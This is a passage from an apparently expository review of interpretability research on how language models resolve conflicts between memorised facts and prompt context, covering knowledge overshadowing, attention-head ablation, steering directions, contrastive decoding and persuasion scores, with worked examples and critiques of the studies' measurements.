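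To explain the rise and fall of the overshadowing rate, Huang and colleagues tracked how much of the training loss came from subordinate prompts. Loss is the penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. Suppose a group has five dominant statements and one exception, each with a loss of 10. The exception then accounts for 10/60, or 17%, of the total, and training mostly improves the dominant answers. Once the model has learned these, their losses might be 0.5 each, while the exception's has grown to 12. The exception now accounts for 12/14.5, or 83%, so further training mostly improves it. In their plots, the overshadowing rate starts to fall when this share is near its peak.

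This account is plausible, but the plots would look much the same under any other, because whenever a model learns the frequent answers first, the remaining loss has to come from the exceptions. The preprint doesn't test whether recovery comes sooner when the exceptions are given more weight in the loss, which would be a stronger test.

A rate near 100% in this study may also not show one piece of knowledge overriding another. As in the 2024 location task, the pairings are arbitrary, so the model may not have learned the exception yet, and recovery would be learning it for the first time. Some circuit research also suggests this. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) followed circuits through continued training on new facts and found that the circuits first form and the model then refines them. The high-attention heads that appear during recovery could be the circuit for a newly learned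 fact, and the overshadowing rate does not distinguish this from a stored fact that a familiar one no longer overrides.

A smaller study fine-tuned a pretrained 70-million-parameter model on the data about fictional devices and creatures. Larger datasets again slowed recovery, and recovery was slower than with random tokens. The model learned the frequent pattern almost at once, so there was little or no onset phase.

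Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial-scale models such as Llama 2 still show overshadowing because the effect of training on trillions of varied tokens outweighs larger models' faster recovery. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments, which trained models repeatedly on the same small dataset. A rare fact may appear only a few times in a large model's training data.

### Why larger models can look both worse and better

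Zhang and colleagues proposed a law in which larger models overshadow more. In the Pythia study, larger models start overshadowing sooner but also recover sooner. These results can both be right if the two teams measured at different points in training, as these invented rates illustrate.

| Epoch | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 90% | 30% |
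| 40 | 10% | 0% |

Larger models overshadow more than smaller ones after epoch 2 but less after epoch 20, so testing at only one of those points would miss the reversal.

The two set-ups are otherwise similar. Both teams trained Pythia models with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16. Both have settings with five dominant statements per exception and a prompt five times as long as its cue. Zhang and colleagues could still have measured early, even though they write that they trained "until the model converges", because a model can appear to have converged while it still gets every exception wrong. With 100 dominant statements at a loss of 0.01 and one exception at a loss of 5, the average loss is only 0.06.

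The number of updates also suggests that the measurement was taken early in training. Zhang and colleagues list 11,800 synthetic statements and 40 epochs, or at most 29,500 updates in batches of 16. Huang and colleagues' models take about 27,000 updates in a single epoch on 2.6 million tokens. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues' models saw each exception 40 times and had far fewer exceptions to learn. The timing explanation is likely, but it can't be confirmed without the rates at intermediate epochs.

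The 2025 paper's size comparison also varies the number of training updates. The paper's appendix gives a batch size of 1 for GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and 16 for the smaller models, so the larger models received 16 times as many updates over the same number of epochs.

Research on rare facts is consistent with the later part of the Pythia curves. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Kandpal and colleagues, who found that accuracy on such facts rose with the logarithm of model size, with an R² of 0.98 within the BLOOM model family. This doesn't test overshadowing directly, because a larger model could know more rare facts and still give the familiar answer more often when it makes a mistake.

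The Pythia study is stronger evidence about model size than the law, because it compares models of a single design and follows them through the whole rise and fall, whereas the law is fitted to one measurement per model across several families. Larger models probably overshadow more only during one stage of training.

### Four corrected answers

Huang and colleagues present four cases from the recovery phase of their fine-tuned 410-million-parameter model. For each prompt, they used the automatically inferred labels to build a circuit and looked for the number of edges that gives the highest M. Because M rises and falls several times as edges are added, they first tried edge counts at regular intervals and then searched more finely around the best one.

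The table gives each token's probability in the full model and in the circuit. For case 1, the two columns are swapped relative to the original, for reasons explained below.

| Case | Y_dom: full model → circuit | Y_sub: full model → circuit | M: full model → circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Time": 73.7% → 15.0% | "Tem": 20.4% → 32.2% | −1.28 → 0.76 |
| 2 | "Wave": 37.2% → 3.8% | "E": 17.7% → 46.3% | −0.75 → 2.49 |
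| 3 | "Transfer": 49.3% → 28.0% | "Emit": 2.4% → 47.2% | −3.02 → 0.52 |
| 4 | "Output": 91.9% → 2.1% | "St": 6.7% → 51.0% | −2.62 → 3.20 |

As printed, the logits in case 1 show the circuit making the answer worse. The full model's logits are 16.18 for "Tem" and 15.42 for "Time", so M is +0.76. The circuit's are 19.75 and 21.03, so M is −1.28. But the same row lists M as −1.283 for the full model and 0.764 for the circuit. Swapping the logits between the two columns makes them match the listed values. Swapping Y_dom and Y_sub would not, because it would give −0.76 for the full model and 1.28 for the circuit. The logits in the other three cases match the listed values.

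With that correction, the circuit ranks the chosen Y_sub first in all four cases. The full model had already ranked Y_sub second in three of them.

The familiar answers in cases 2 to 4 also appear in their prompts, which mention "psionic wave emitters", "energy transfer efficiency" and "residual energy output". Language models often repeat words from the prompt, so "Output" might rank first because the model is copying it. The training answers may begin with these same words, in which case copying and a stored association would both make them more likely. Replacing "output" in the prompt with a synonym would help distinguish the two explanations. If "Output" still ranked first, copying that word couldn't be the reason.

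Copying could also explain some of the corrected answers. "Tem" may be the start of "Temporal", and the prompt in case 1 contains "temporal". In case 4, the cue is "conduit field spikes". The token "Field" was outside the full model's top five, so its probability was below 0.05%, but in the circuit it is 35.2%, second only to "St". Pruning seems to have made the cue more influential in general, so that one of its words became a leading candidate. This is consistent with the method's aim, but it is a cruder effect than retrieving the fact associated with the cue.

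The results also stop at the first token, so they don't show whether the circuits went on to complete the right answers.

### Does the circuit explain the override?

Huang and colleagues describe the corrected answers as "demonstrating the elimination of the overshadowing effect". The examples show that removing edges can change the answer, but they are weak evidence that the circuit has isolated the cause, because the search chooses the edge count that puts Y_sub furthest ahead of Y_dom, and a correction then counts as successful if Y_sub is ahead.

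Trying many circuits makes it likely that at least one will succeed by chance. If M varied randomly around −1 with a standard deviation of 1, the best of 50 independent circuits would have an M of about +1.25 on average. Real circuits of similar size share most of their edges, so trying 50 of them gives fewer than 50 independent chances. Still, M has several peaks as edges are added, so whether a circuit corrects the error can depend on how many edges it includes.

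A simple control would be to run the same search for a wrong answer, such as "Flow" in case 3, which the full model ranked fourth, just above the chosen "Emit". If the search could bring "Flow" to rank 1 as easily, its success with "Emit" would reveal little about what the model had learned. A second control would be to fix the number of edges using one set of prompts and test that number on others. The preprint reports neither control, and it describes its circuits as specific to each prompt.

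Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the full model. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) defines it as

faithfulness = (1 − |F(M) − F(C)| / F(M)) × 100%

where F(M) and F(C) are the performance of the full model and the circuit. (M stands for the model here and not for the lead of Y_sub.) A circuit that was responsible for an overshadowing error should reproduce the error. Taking F to be the probability of the familiar answer, the four circuits have a faithfulness of 20%, 10%, 57% and 2%. They are better described as edited versions of the model than as explanations of what it did.

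The edges left out of the circuit didn't necessarily cause the override, because pruning can also create effects that the full model doesn't have. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) used a related score on which 1 means that a circuit matches the model. One of its circuits scored 3.48, far overshooting the preference it was supposed to explain. Lowering the threshold restored more of the model and moved the score slowly and unevenly towards 1. A large lead for Y_sub in a heavily pruned circuit may likewise depend on how much of the model is missing.

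Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores change considerably with seemingly minor choices about how to remove the rest of the model. They argue that the task a circuit has to perform depends on that choice. In PhantomCircuit, the corrupt prompt is one such choice. Contrasting "singer" with "leader" tests for components that tell two occupations apart, whereas contrasting "singer" with "something" tests for any response to a specific noun. The placeholder can also change the length of the prompt, and the preprint doesn't explain how the activations are lined up when one word replaces the three in "Conduit field spikes".

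The circuits may also be unstable. Méloux and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, using GPT-2 small and two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. They redrew the data 100 times, reworded prompts, and changed the corrupt prompts and the settings. Almost every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. On one task in GPT-2 small, exact patching was computationally feasible, and it showed that an edge's effect already varied widely from one prompt to another. The approximations added to that variation.

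Huang and colleagues measure the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 400 edges each that share 200 have an index of 200/600, or 0.33. They check one source of instability by looking for nodes that survive at several thresholds. But each of their recovery circuits comes from a single pair of prompts, so they can't average over prompts to reduce variation. They also don't report how much of a circuit remains after rewording the prompt or replacing "something" with another word.

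## Which attention heads carry the remembered answer and which carry the prompt

PhantomCircuit looks for the components behind one answer to one prompt. Other researchers have looked for components that play the same role across many prompts, usually by putting a false statement in the prompt. For example, they tell the model "The capital of France is Rome" and then ask for the capital of France. The model can give the remembered answer, "Paris", from its weights or the stated answer, "Rome", from the prompt, so researchers can look for components that favour one source over the other.

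### Memory heads and context heads

An attention head outputs a vector, which the model adds to a running total called the residual stream. One tests a head by multiplying its output by a factor and comparing the probability of an answer before and after. Multiplying by 0 removes the head, or "knocks it out", and multiplying by 2 doubles its contribution. If removing a head lowers the probability of "Rome" from 0.60 to 0.35 and raises that of "Paris" from 0.30 to 0.50, the head was making "Rome" more likely and "Paris" less likely on that prompt.

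Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, analysed GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using only questions that the models answered correctly without the false statement. They found "memory heads" in the middle and late layers, which favoured the remembered answer, and "context heads", which favoured the answer stated in the prompt.

They then used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one head, to choose which heads to remove. For each head, they reran the original prompt, replacing that head's output with its output from a run that had a placeholder instead of "Rome" and freezing every other head at its original output. They scored the head by how much this changed the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". They used a similar procedure to score heads for the remembered answer.

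Removing the selected heads, a method called PH3, raised the share of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7% on questions about capitals, averaged over eight models. Removing heads that worked against the prompt raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Removing heads chosen on capitals also affected answers about other facts, though often less. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 59.2% to 97.9% for capitals but only from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

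Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads may be mutually exclusive during a conflict. They cautioned that the heads might have other functions, and that they hadn't tested how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

### Heads that change sides

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, repeated the removal test with three kinds of prompt: one with no false statement, one with a single false sentence, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of tennis," and one with a paragraph about James's brilliant tennis career. Across six kinds of facts, Gemma-2b gave the true answer to 78.1% of the first kind, 11.3% of the second and 0.2% of the third.

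The table shows how removing each of four heads from Gemma, one at a time, changed the probabilities of its answers to questions about capitals. These were the heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after one false sentence. Each cell gives the change in an answer's probability, first after one false sentence and then after a false paragraph.

| Head removed | Stated answer | Remembered answer |
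|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18, then +0.04 | −0.03, then −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16, then +0.08 | −0.04, then −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13, then −0.17 | −0.08, then +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11, then −0.13 | −0.03, then +0.07 |

The last two heads supported the remembered answer against a single sentence and the stated answer against it when the prompt had a full paragraph. (The paper calls all four "context heads", although under the 2024 definition a head whose removal helps the stated answer is a memory head. The reversal is the same under either name.)

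Removing several helpful heads together also gave uneven results. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the remembered answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12 and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Path patching can't predict this because it freezes the other heads while it scores each one. When PH3 then removes heads, the later heads receive a different input and can behave differently.

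Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads contribute to memory and context at once, which they call superposition. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, that a head's net effect can reverse between prompts. Their case for both contributions occurring together comes from a mathematical model, a transformer with two layers and one head in each. It has to recall facts and also copy a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word. The first head marks each token with the one before it, so that the second can find the word to copy. But the second head also looks at the subject of the fact and outputs the remembered answer. Its final choice is the remembered answer if

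exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

Here C₁ and C₂ are the attention scores for the word to copy and the subject, and C₃ and C₄ are how strongly the head writes the stated answer and the remembered one. With C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1 and C₄ = 2, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4, so the model copies the stated answer, although the same head also adds support for the remembered one. They also show that ordinary training produces such a head in a simplified version of this set-up.

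### Running the model twice

Their remedy, JuICE (Just Run Twice), first selects heads that help the desired answer, or at least don't hurt it, on every type of prompt. It needs only four examples to choose the heads, plus a validation set to choose how strongly to scale them. It then runs the model once without changes and saves the chosen heads' outputs. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of those outputs, using a negative scale to suppress a head.

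The two-head model shows why this differs from removal. Suppose we want the remembered answer, and the second head attends only to the subject and the word to copy. Without the first head, C₁ effectively falls to 0, so the second head mostly supports the remembered answer. Removing both heads loses that support. JuICE subtracts the output that the second head produced in the first run and keeps the output it produces in the second.

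| Second head's contribution | Stated answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Both heads removed | 0 | 0 |
| Saved outputs subtracted | −0.46 | 0.92 |

The next table gives the percentage of true answers in real models, averaged over the six kinds of facts. PH3 had 200 examples for choosing heads. "One run" is JuICE without the second run.

| Model | Method | No false statement | One sentence | Paragraph |
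|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | Unedited | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| | One run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| | JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unedited | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| | PH3 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| | One run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| | JuICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

JuICE restores accuracy almost to the level the models reach when the prompt contains no false statement. The remembered answer was therefore still available in most cases where the unedited model gave the prompt's answer. PH3 damaged Gemma's recall even without a conflict, especially on questions about who wrote a book, where accuracy fell from 73.0% to 33.3%.

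JuICE can also push a model towards the prompt. On MemoTrap's proverbs, where the prompt asks for an unusual last word, it raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 26.6% to 77.1%, while context-aware decoding reached 28.6%. Li and colleagues chose the heads using examples from this task, so it is the easiest test. On the other three MemoTrap tasks and NQ-Swap, the average gain was 14.5 points for Gemma, 27.1 for Llama 2 and 16.5 for Llama 3.

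These results make it risky to name one head as the source of an override. Huang and colleagues give the head a5.h1, which attends to the cue, a central role in their explanation of a corrected answer in a Pythia model. Even if removing that head restored the familiar answer, this would show only what the head contributes on that prompt, given the output of earlier layers. A longer or more persuasive prompt could reverse its effect. A claim about the head's general role needs tests on several kinds of prompt, with a check for how later heads respond.

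### One direction for relying on the prompt

A model might also contain a general setting for how much to rely on the prompt, separate from the heads that supply the answers. Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for one using pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same false statement and the same question, but one includes an instruction to ignore the context and the other an instruction to follow only the context. Any difference between the two runs must therefore come from the instruction.

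They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then copied attention outputs at the last token from one run of a pair into the other. Copying them in layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The stated answer became likely only after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to set which source to use, and later layers seem to fetch the answer.

The next step was to compress this setting into a single direction, a vector u of length 1. If h is the model's internal state after layer 16, the edited state is

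h′ = h − (u·h)u + cu

This replaces h's component along u with the value c. For example, in two dimensions, if u = (1, 0), h = (3, 4) and c = −6, the edited state is (−6, 4). Minder and colleagues trained u so that swapping this component between paired runs would switch the model's answers. Then they deleted the written instructions and set c to 6 for the stated answer or −6 for the remembered one.

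A question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly under both settings. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with the direction alone and 95% with written instructions. The same direction also worked in the instruct model without fine-tuning, which scored 73% with no examples in its prompt. The base model, which isn't trained to follow instructions, scored 0% with the direction and no examples, but with ten examples in the prompt it scored higher with the direction than with written instructions.

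They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B v0.3. Each family has its own direction, which also works in that family's other versions.

Training a direction to switch answers shows that the direction can control the model's answer, but the unedited model might not use it. Minder and colleagues provide some evidence that it does. Across configurations of Llama, those that did better at the task also had a larger difference along the direction u between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908.

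### Steering with the authority of a claim

Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested more directly whether unedited models use such directions, in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* They varied how authoritative a false claim sounded, writing "The grass is definitely purple" in one prompt and describing the same claim as an unverified rumour in another. The model then chose among twelve colours.

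They computed the direction from prompts with true claims only, subtracting the average internal state for low-authority wording from the average for high-authority wording, so they did not fit the direction to the conflict they later used it to resolve. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts with false claims raised the rate at which the model gave the stated answer from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%.

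They also varied authority through the credibility of the source, cited evidence, consensus and first-person confidence. In both Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B, a direction learned from any one of wording, credibility, evidence or consensus also increased reliance on the prompt for the other cues that the model responded to. First-person confidence was the exception in Qwen, which mostly ignored it. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered the share of stated answers by only about one percentage point, and the direction learned from that change had little effect on any kind of prompt. Directions learned from the other cues could still shift Qwen's answers on the confidence prompts.

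To test whether the unedited model uses the directions, they exchanged the natural values along them between matched high-authority and low-authority prompts, at eight layers. The measure is called gap closure:

gap closure = (rise in low-authority prompts + fall in high-authority prompts) / original gap

Suppose the shares of stated answers are 90% and 14%, a gap of 76 points. If the exchange changes them to 64% and 40%, the gap shrinks to 24 points, so gap closure is 52 / 76 = 68%. The reported gap closure is 68% for Qwen2.5-7B, 56% for Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for OLMo-2-7B.

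Each percentage is the sum of two movements divided by one gap, so a complete exchange would score 200% rather than 100%. On average, the swaps moved answers about 34%, 28% and 15% of the way to the other condition. Random directions had almost no effect, but a stricter control uses directions that match the typical variation in the model's internal states. The authority directions did 7 times as well as the best of these in Qwen but only 1.2 times as well in Llama, and the advantage in OLMo was marginal. The evidence that the unedited model uses the authority direction is therefore good for Qwen and weak for the other two.

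The directions also transferred poorly to other facts. On questions about what objects are made of, Qwen's colour directions closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for directions learned on that task. Between facts about countries and facts about US states, a transferred direction separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly, but exchanging values along it at any single layer closed at most 3.8% of the gap. Shih and colleagues leave open the possibility that edits at several layers would close more.

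### Components that the output layer barely expresses

Directions in a model's internal state differ in how strongly they affect the token scores, and the logit lens misses the weakest ones. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2026) studied the weakest 5% of these directions, known as the dark space, in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

They shuffled the dark components among the tokens of a prompt in layers 20 to 23, leaving the rest of the state in place. As a control, they shuffled enough components with a moderate effect on the output layer to damage ordinary text prediction by the same amount. The table shows how often the target answer was more likely than the alternative. For the first two datasets, the target is the answer in a passage that contradicts the model's memory. The last three test recall without a passage.

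| Dataset | Qwen: unedited | Control | Dark | Llama: unedited | Control | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen, the dark shuffle severely reduced use of the passage but left recall almost intact. The effect in Llama was in the same direction but much smaller.

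Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a third answer on NQ-Swap, a plausible name that did not appear in the passage and was not the remembered answer. When the dark shuffle made the passage's answer less likely, the remembered answer and this unrelated name became more likely by almost the same amount. The model had lost access to the passage, but the shuffle did not specifically favor the remembered answer. A measurement that compares only the passage's answer and the remembered answer can therefore be misleading, because the remembered answer can become the more likely of the two without memory having become any stronger.

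They turned the finding into a score, the Dark Matter Ratio, which is the length of the dark part of an internal state divided by the length of the whole state. If the dark part has length 3 and the whole state has length 5, the ratio is 0.6. A higher ratio indicates more use of the prompt. They also built DarkLens, a detector for answers that a supplied text doesn't support, by combining the ratio with a measure of how much the MLPs change the model's predictions.

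A detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5. Across six models, DarkLens had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.71 on short news summaries. On question answering with Llama-2-7B, the ratio alone reached 0.72, while the same calculation with random directions reached 0.52. The ratio carries some information about a model's use of the prompt, but it isn't accurate enough to determine why the model gave a particular answer.

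### From a stated answer to an ignored cue

Intervening on a model can show whether it recalled an answer or copied it from the prompt, which the answer's rank alone cannot show. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital. It chose the true answer 97.6% of the time. When they blocked the model's attention to different parts of the prompt, the results indicated that it was copying the answer from the true sentence instead of recalling it.

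It's less clear that the same heads and directions explain why a model ignores "singer" in "A famous singer in North Korea is". The false statements in these studies contain an answer, such as "Rome", that a context head can copy. The singer prompt contains neither "Kim Jong Un" nor "Hyon Song-wol", so both have to come from the weights, and making the model rely more on memory wouldn't favour one over the other. MemoTrap is closer, because the model has to follow an instruction that conflicts with a familiar phrase, but its proverb prompts also contain the required last word.

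The closest test may be the arithmetic task in Minder and colleagues' study. One prompt redefines 5 as 9 and asks for (5 + 1) / 2. The usual answer is 3, but the redefinition makes it 5, which the model has to work out. Steering along the direction had some success on this task, but both steering and fine-tuning worked better when the prompt stated the final answer. This suggests that copying is part of what the direction controls.

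A direct test would apply these edits to prompts like the singer example and check whether the right singer gains more than other plausible names. It would also need a cue the model can use. The confidence result in Qwen suggests that comparing prompts with and without a word the model ignores may not yield a useful steering direction. A direction taken from a more effective cue might change the answer, but it could do so by increasing the influence of the whole prompt, including "North Korea".

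## Changing the context or instruction and following the remembered answer

Deleting a word from a prompt can also change the question, as removing "North Korea" from the singer prompt does. An experimenter can instead keep the question and change the text around it, for example by adding a false statement, telling the model to use or ignore that statement, or replacing neighbouring words at random. The remembered answer and its rival then stay the same in every condition, so the experimenter can compare their ranks and probabilities across conditions.

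### Opposite instructions for the same question

*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) pairs false statements with questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark in which most answers require combining several facts. For example, the question "What's Roberto Merhi's country's official language?" comes with the statement that the official language of Spain is Arabic. The remembered answer is "Spanish", and the stated answer is "Arabic". A positive instruction tells the model to answer faithfully from the context, and a negative one tells it to answer from its own knowledge.

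To compare the two answers, one has to choose the right token. Suppose the remembered answer is "United Kingdom" and the stated answer is "United States". With invented numbers, "United" might have a probability of 0.9 under both instructions, while "Kingdom", the next token, has 0.8 under the negative instruction and 0.1 under the positive one. A measurement at the first token would find that the instruction had no effect, although it changed the answer. *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) and *Context-DPO* (2024) use this pair of countries to explain an algorithm that finds the first token at which the answers differ. *PromptCD* uses the same algorithm:

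1. List the text that the two answers share, here "United".
2. Go through the model's output one position at a time, skipping positions where the top token isn't part of either answer, such as "Answer" or a colon.
3. At the first remaining position, go down the vocabulary from the most probable token. If the first match is shared text, move on to the next position.
4. Otherwise, record the score of the most probable token from each answer.

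The printed algorithm can score the wrong token because it also accepts fragments of an answer. For example, "is" is a fragment of "Spanish", so if a model wrote "The official language of Spain is Arabic", the algorithm could stop at "is" and count that token's score towards "Spanish". An implementation can prevent this by accepting only tokens that begin an answer, but the printed steps don't include that rule. *Parameters vs. Context* (2025), which adapts the algorithm, describes the same substring matching.

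Bi and colleagues found that the positive instruction raised the scores of stated answers and made them rank first much more often, while the scores of remembered answers stayed about the same or fell slightly. The negative instruction raised the scores of remembered answers and barely affected stated ones. They plot these shifts without listing the values or naming the model, so the size of the shifts is less clear than their direction.

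They do give figures for six questions put to Llama-2-7B-chat. The next table shows the remembered answer's lead, which is its logit minus the stated answer's logit. "Before" is the question alone, and "after" adds both the false statement and the positive instruction, so these cases don't show the effect of the instruction alone.

| Remembered / stated answer | Lead of remembered answer: before → after | Rank of stated answer: before → after |
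|---|---|---|
| "United" (States) / "Bulgaria" | 11.06 → −6.29 | 186 → 1 |
| "English" / "Italian" | 9.76 → −0.30 | 25 → 1 |
| "Europe" / "Asia" | 7.39 → −0.69 | 3 → 1 |
| "French" / "English" | 7.06 → 0.52 | 4 → 2 |
| "Spanish" / "Arabic" | 2.00 → 1.29 | 11 → 2 |
| "Europe" / "Australia" | 13.66 → 4.64 | 12 → 3 |

In the last three rows, the remembered answer stayed at rank 1. Bi and colleagues call such cases "stubborn knowledge" and say that often only a very small gap remains. This is true of "French", which fell from about 1,160 times to 1.7 times as probable as "English". But "Europe" was still about 100 times as probable as "Australia".

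Ranks alone would be a misleading measure of these changes. "Arabic" climbed nine places, although the odds against it fell only from 7.4:1 to 3.6:1. "English" climbed just two places in the "French" row, although the odds changed far more there.

The failures might not be evidence of a strong memory either. To answer "Arabic", the model has to recall that Merhi is from Spain and then apply the false statement about Spain. If it associates Merhi directly with "Spanish", it can fail to connect the statement to him and give the remembered answer, even if that memory is weak. Giving the model the same false statement and asking directly for the official language of Spain would help distinguish these explanations.

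### Counting answers from both sources

*PromptCD* then uses contrastive decoding to amplify the difference between the two instructions. For comparison, Bi and colleagues also tested simpler changes to the prompt on four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral v0.3 and Qwen2.5). They reported the memorisation ratio, which is the share of outputs containing the remembered answer divided by the sum of that share and the share containing the stated answer. On Natural Questions with altered passages, an "opinion-based" prompt from earlier work lowered this ratio for Llama 2 from 50.2% to 17.1%, with no change to the model or its decoding.

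The ratio can also barely change when both shares change a lot. On another dataset, ConFiQA, the same type of prompt raised the share of Qwen's outputs containing the stated answer from 43.8% to 89.0% and the share containing the remembered answer from 15.4% to 33.9%, but the ratio rose only from 26.1% to 27.6%. Since the two final shares add up to 123%, at least 23% of the outputs must have contained both answers. An output such as "The document says Arabic, but it is Spanish" would count toward both shares, so the ratio doesn't show which answer the model presented as correct.

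### Persuasion and susceptibility

A pair of instructions gives two readings for each question. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, used hundreds of contexts and looked at the whole answer distribution. Their persuasion score measures how far one context c moves the answers to a question q:

ψ(c, q) = Σ_a p(a|c, q) · log( p(a|c, q) / p(a|q) )

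The sum is over all answers a. The baseline p(a|q) is the average answer distribution over the contexts, which can differ from the distribution for the question alone. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score:

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) · ψ(c, q)

Both are zero if the context makes no difference to the answers. The table gives an invented example in which three models answer a question about the capital of Slovenia. There are two equally likely contexts and only two possible answers, "Ljubljana" and "Oz".

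| Model | "Ljubljana" with context 1 | With context 2 | Average | ψ for context 1 | ψ for context 2 | χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.037 | 0.028 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.217 | 0.117 | 0.167 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |

For context 1 and model A, the calculation is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.2) = 0.037. "Ljubljana" ranks first in both contexts for models A and B, so counting top answers would give the same result for both. Their susceptibility scores differ by a factor of five because context 2 nearly changes model B's answer. In this sense, low susceptibility is a graded version of the top answer staying the same.

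But a low susceptibility score doesn't prove there is a dominant answer. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten capitals in every context has a susceptibility of zero. So does a model that always answers "Oz" because every context names Oz, even if it would answer "Ljubljana" without a context. Interpreting a low score therefore requires checking both the model's answers and the choice of contexts.

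For each of 122 types of fact, Du and colleagues used 100 names, half real and half invented, and 600 contexts, only six of which mentioned any given name. A name's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over all 600 contexts. If the six relevant contexts each had a persuasion score of 3 and the others had zero, the susceptibility would be only 0.03. A low score in this set-up can therefore mean that a model ignores irrelevant contexts, even if relevant ones easily change its answer.

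The results, from Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, still fit the idea that context changes a model's answer less when the subject is familiar. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types of fact when the questions were open, and for 61 when they were yes-or-no. Susceptibility also fell as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training text, with a rank correlation of −0.23. This weak relationship mostly reflects the scarcity of high scores among very common pairs, since rare pairs had both high and low scores.

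Du and colleagues calculated these scores from the next token only, and acknowledge that this is noisy when two answers start with the same token. The persuasion score also doesn't show whether a context made an answer more or less likely. Model C gives "Ljubljana" a probability of 0.90 with one context and 0.10 with the other, yet both contexts have a persuasion score of 0.368.

*How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. The simplest form of its targeted persuasion score is the probability of a chosen answer with the context minus its probability without the context. If "Ljubljana" has a probability of 0.5 without a context, model C's contexts score +0.4 and −0.4. The score also works for answers of several tokens, although the paper's test on 500 questions about official languages still used single tokens. In that test, some false statements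 greatly raised the probability of the stated language in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without making it the top answer. The "French" case in *PromptCD* shows the same pattern, which an experimenter who recorded only the top answer would miss.

### The same false statement in three prompt formats

Du and colleagues varied the contexts but always placed them before the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* varied the prompt's format. It tested newer models on 450 questions, each paired with a sentence that gives a wrong answer, and used monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page as a proxy for how strongly training has established a fact.

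The first format gives the model the false sentence and then the question. In the second, the conversation already contains the model's own answer to the question, and the next message says that a new source disagrees, gives the false sentence and repeats the question. The third format, tested on 100 questions, adds an instruction to use either the document alone or the model's own knowledge. The table shows how often each model followed the false sentence, in percent. The fourth column gives the figure for the least viewed third of subjects, then the figure for the most viewed third.

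| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | The same, least → most viewed | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 → 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 → 71.0 | 6.1 |
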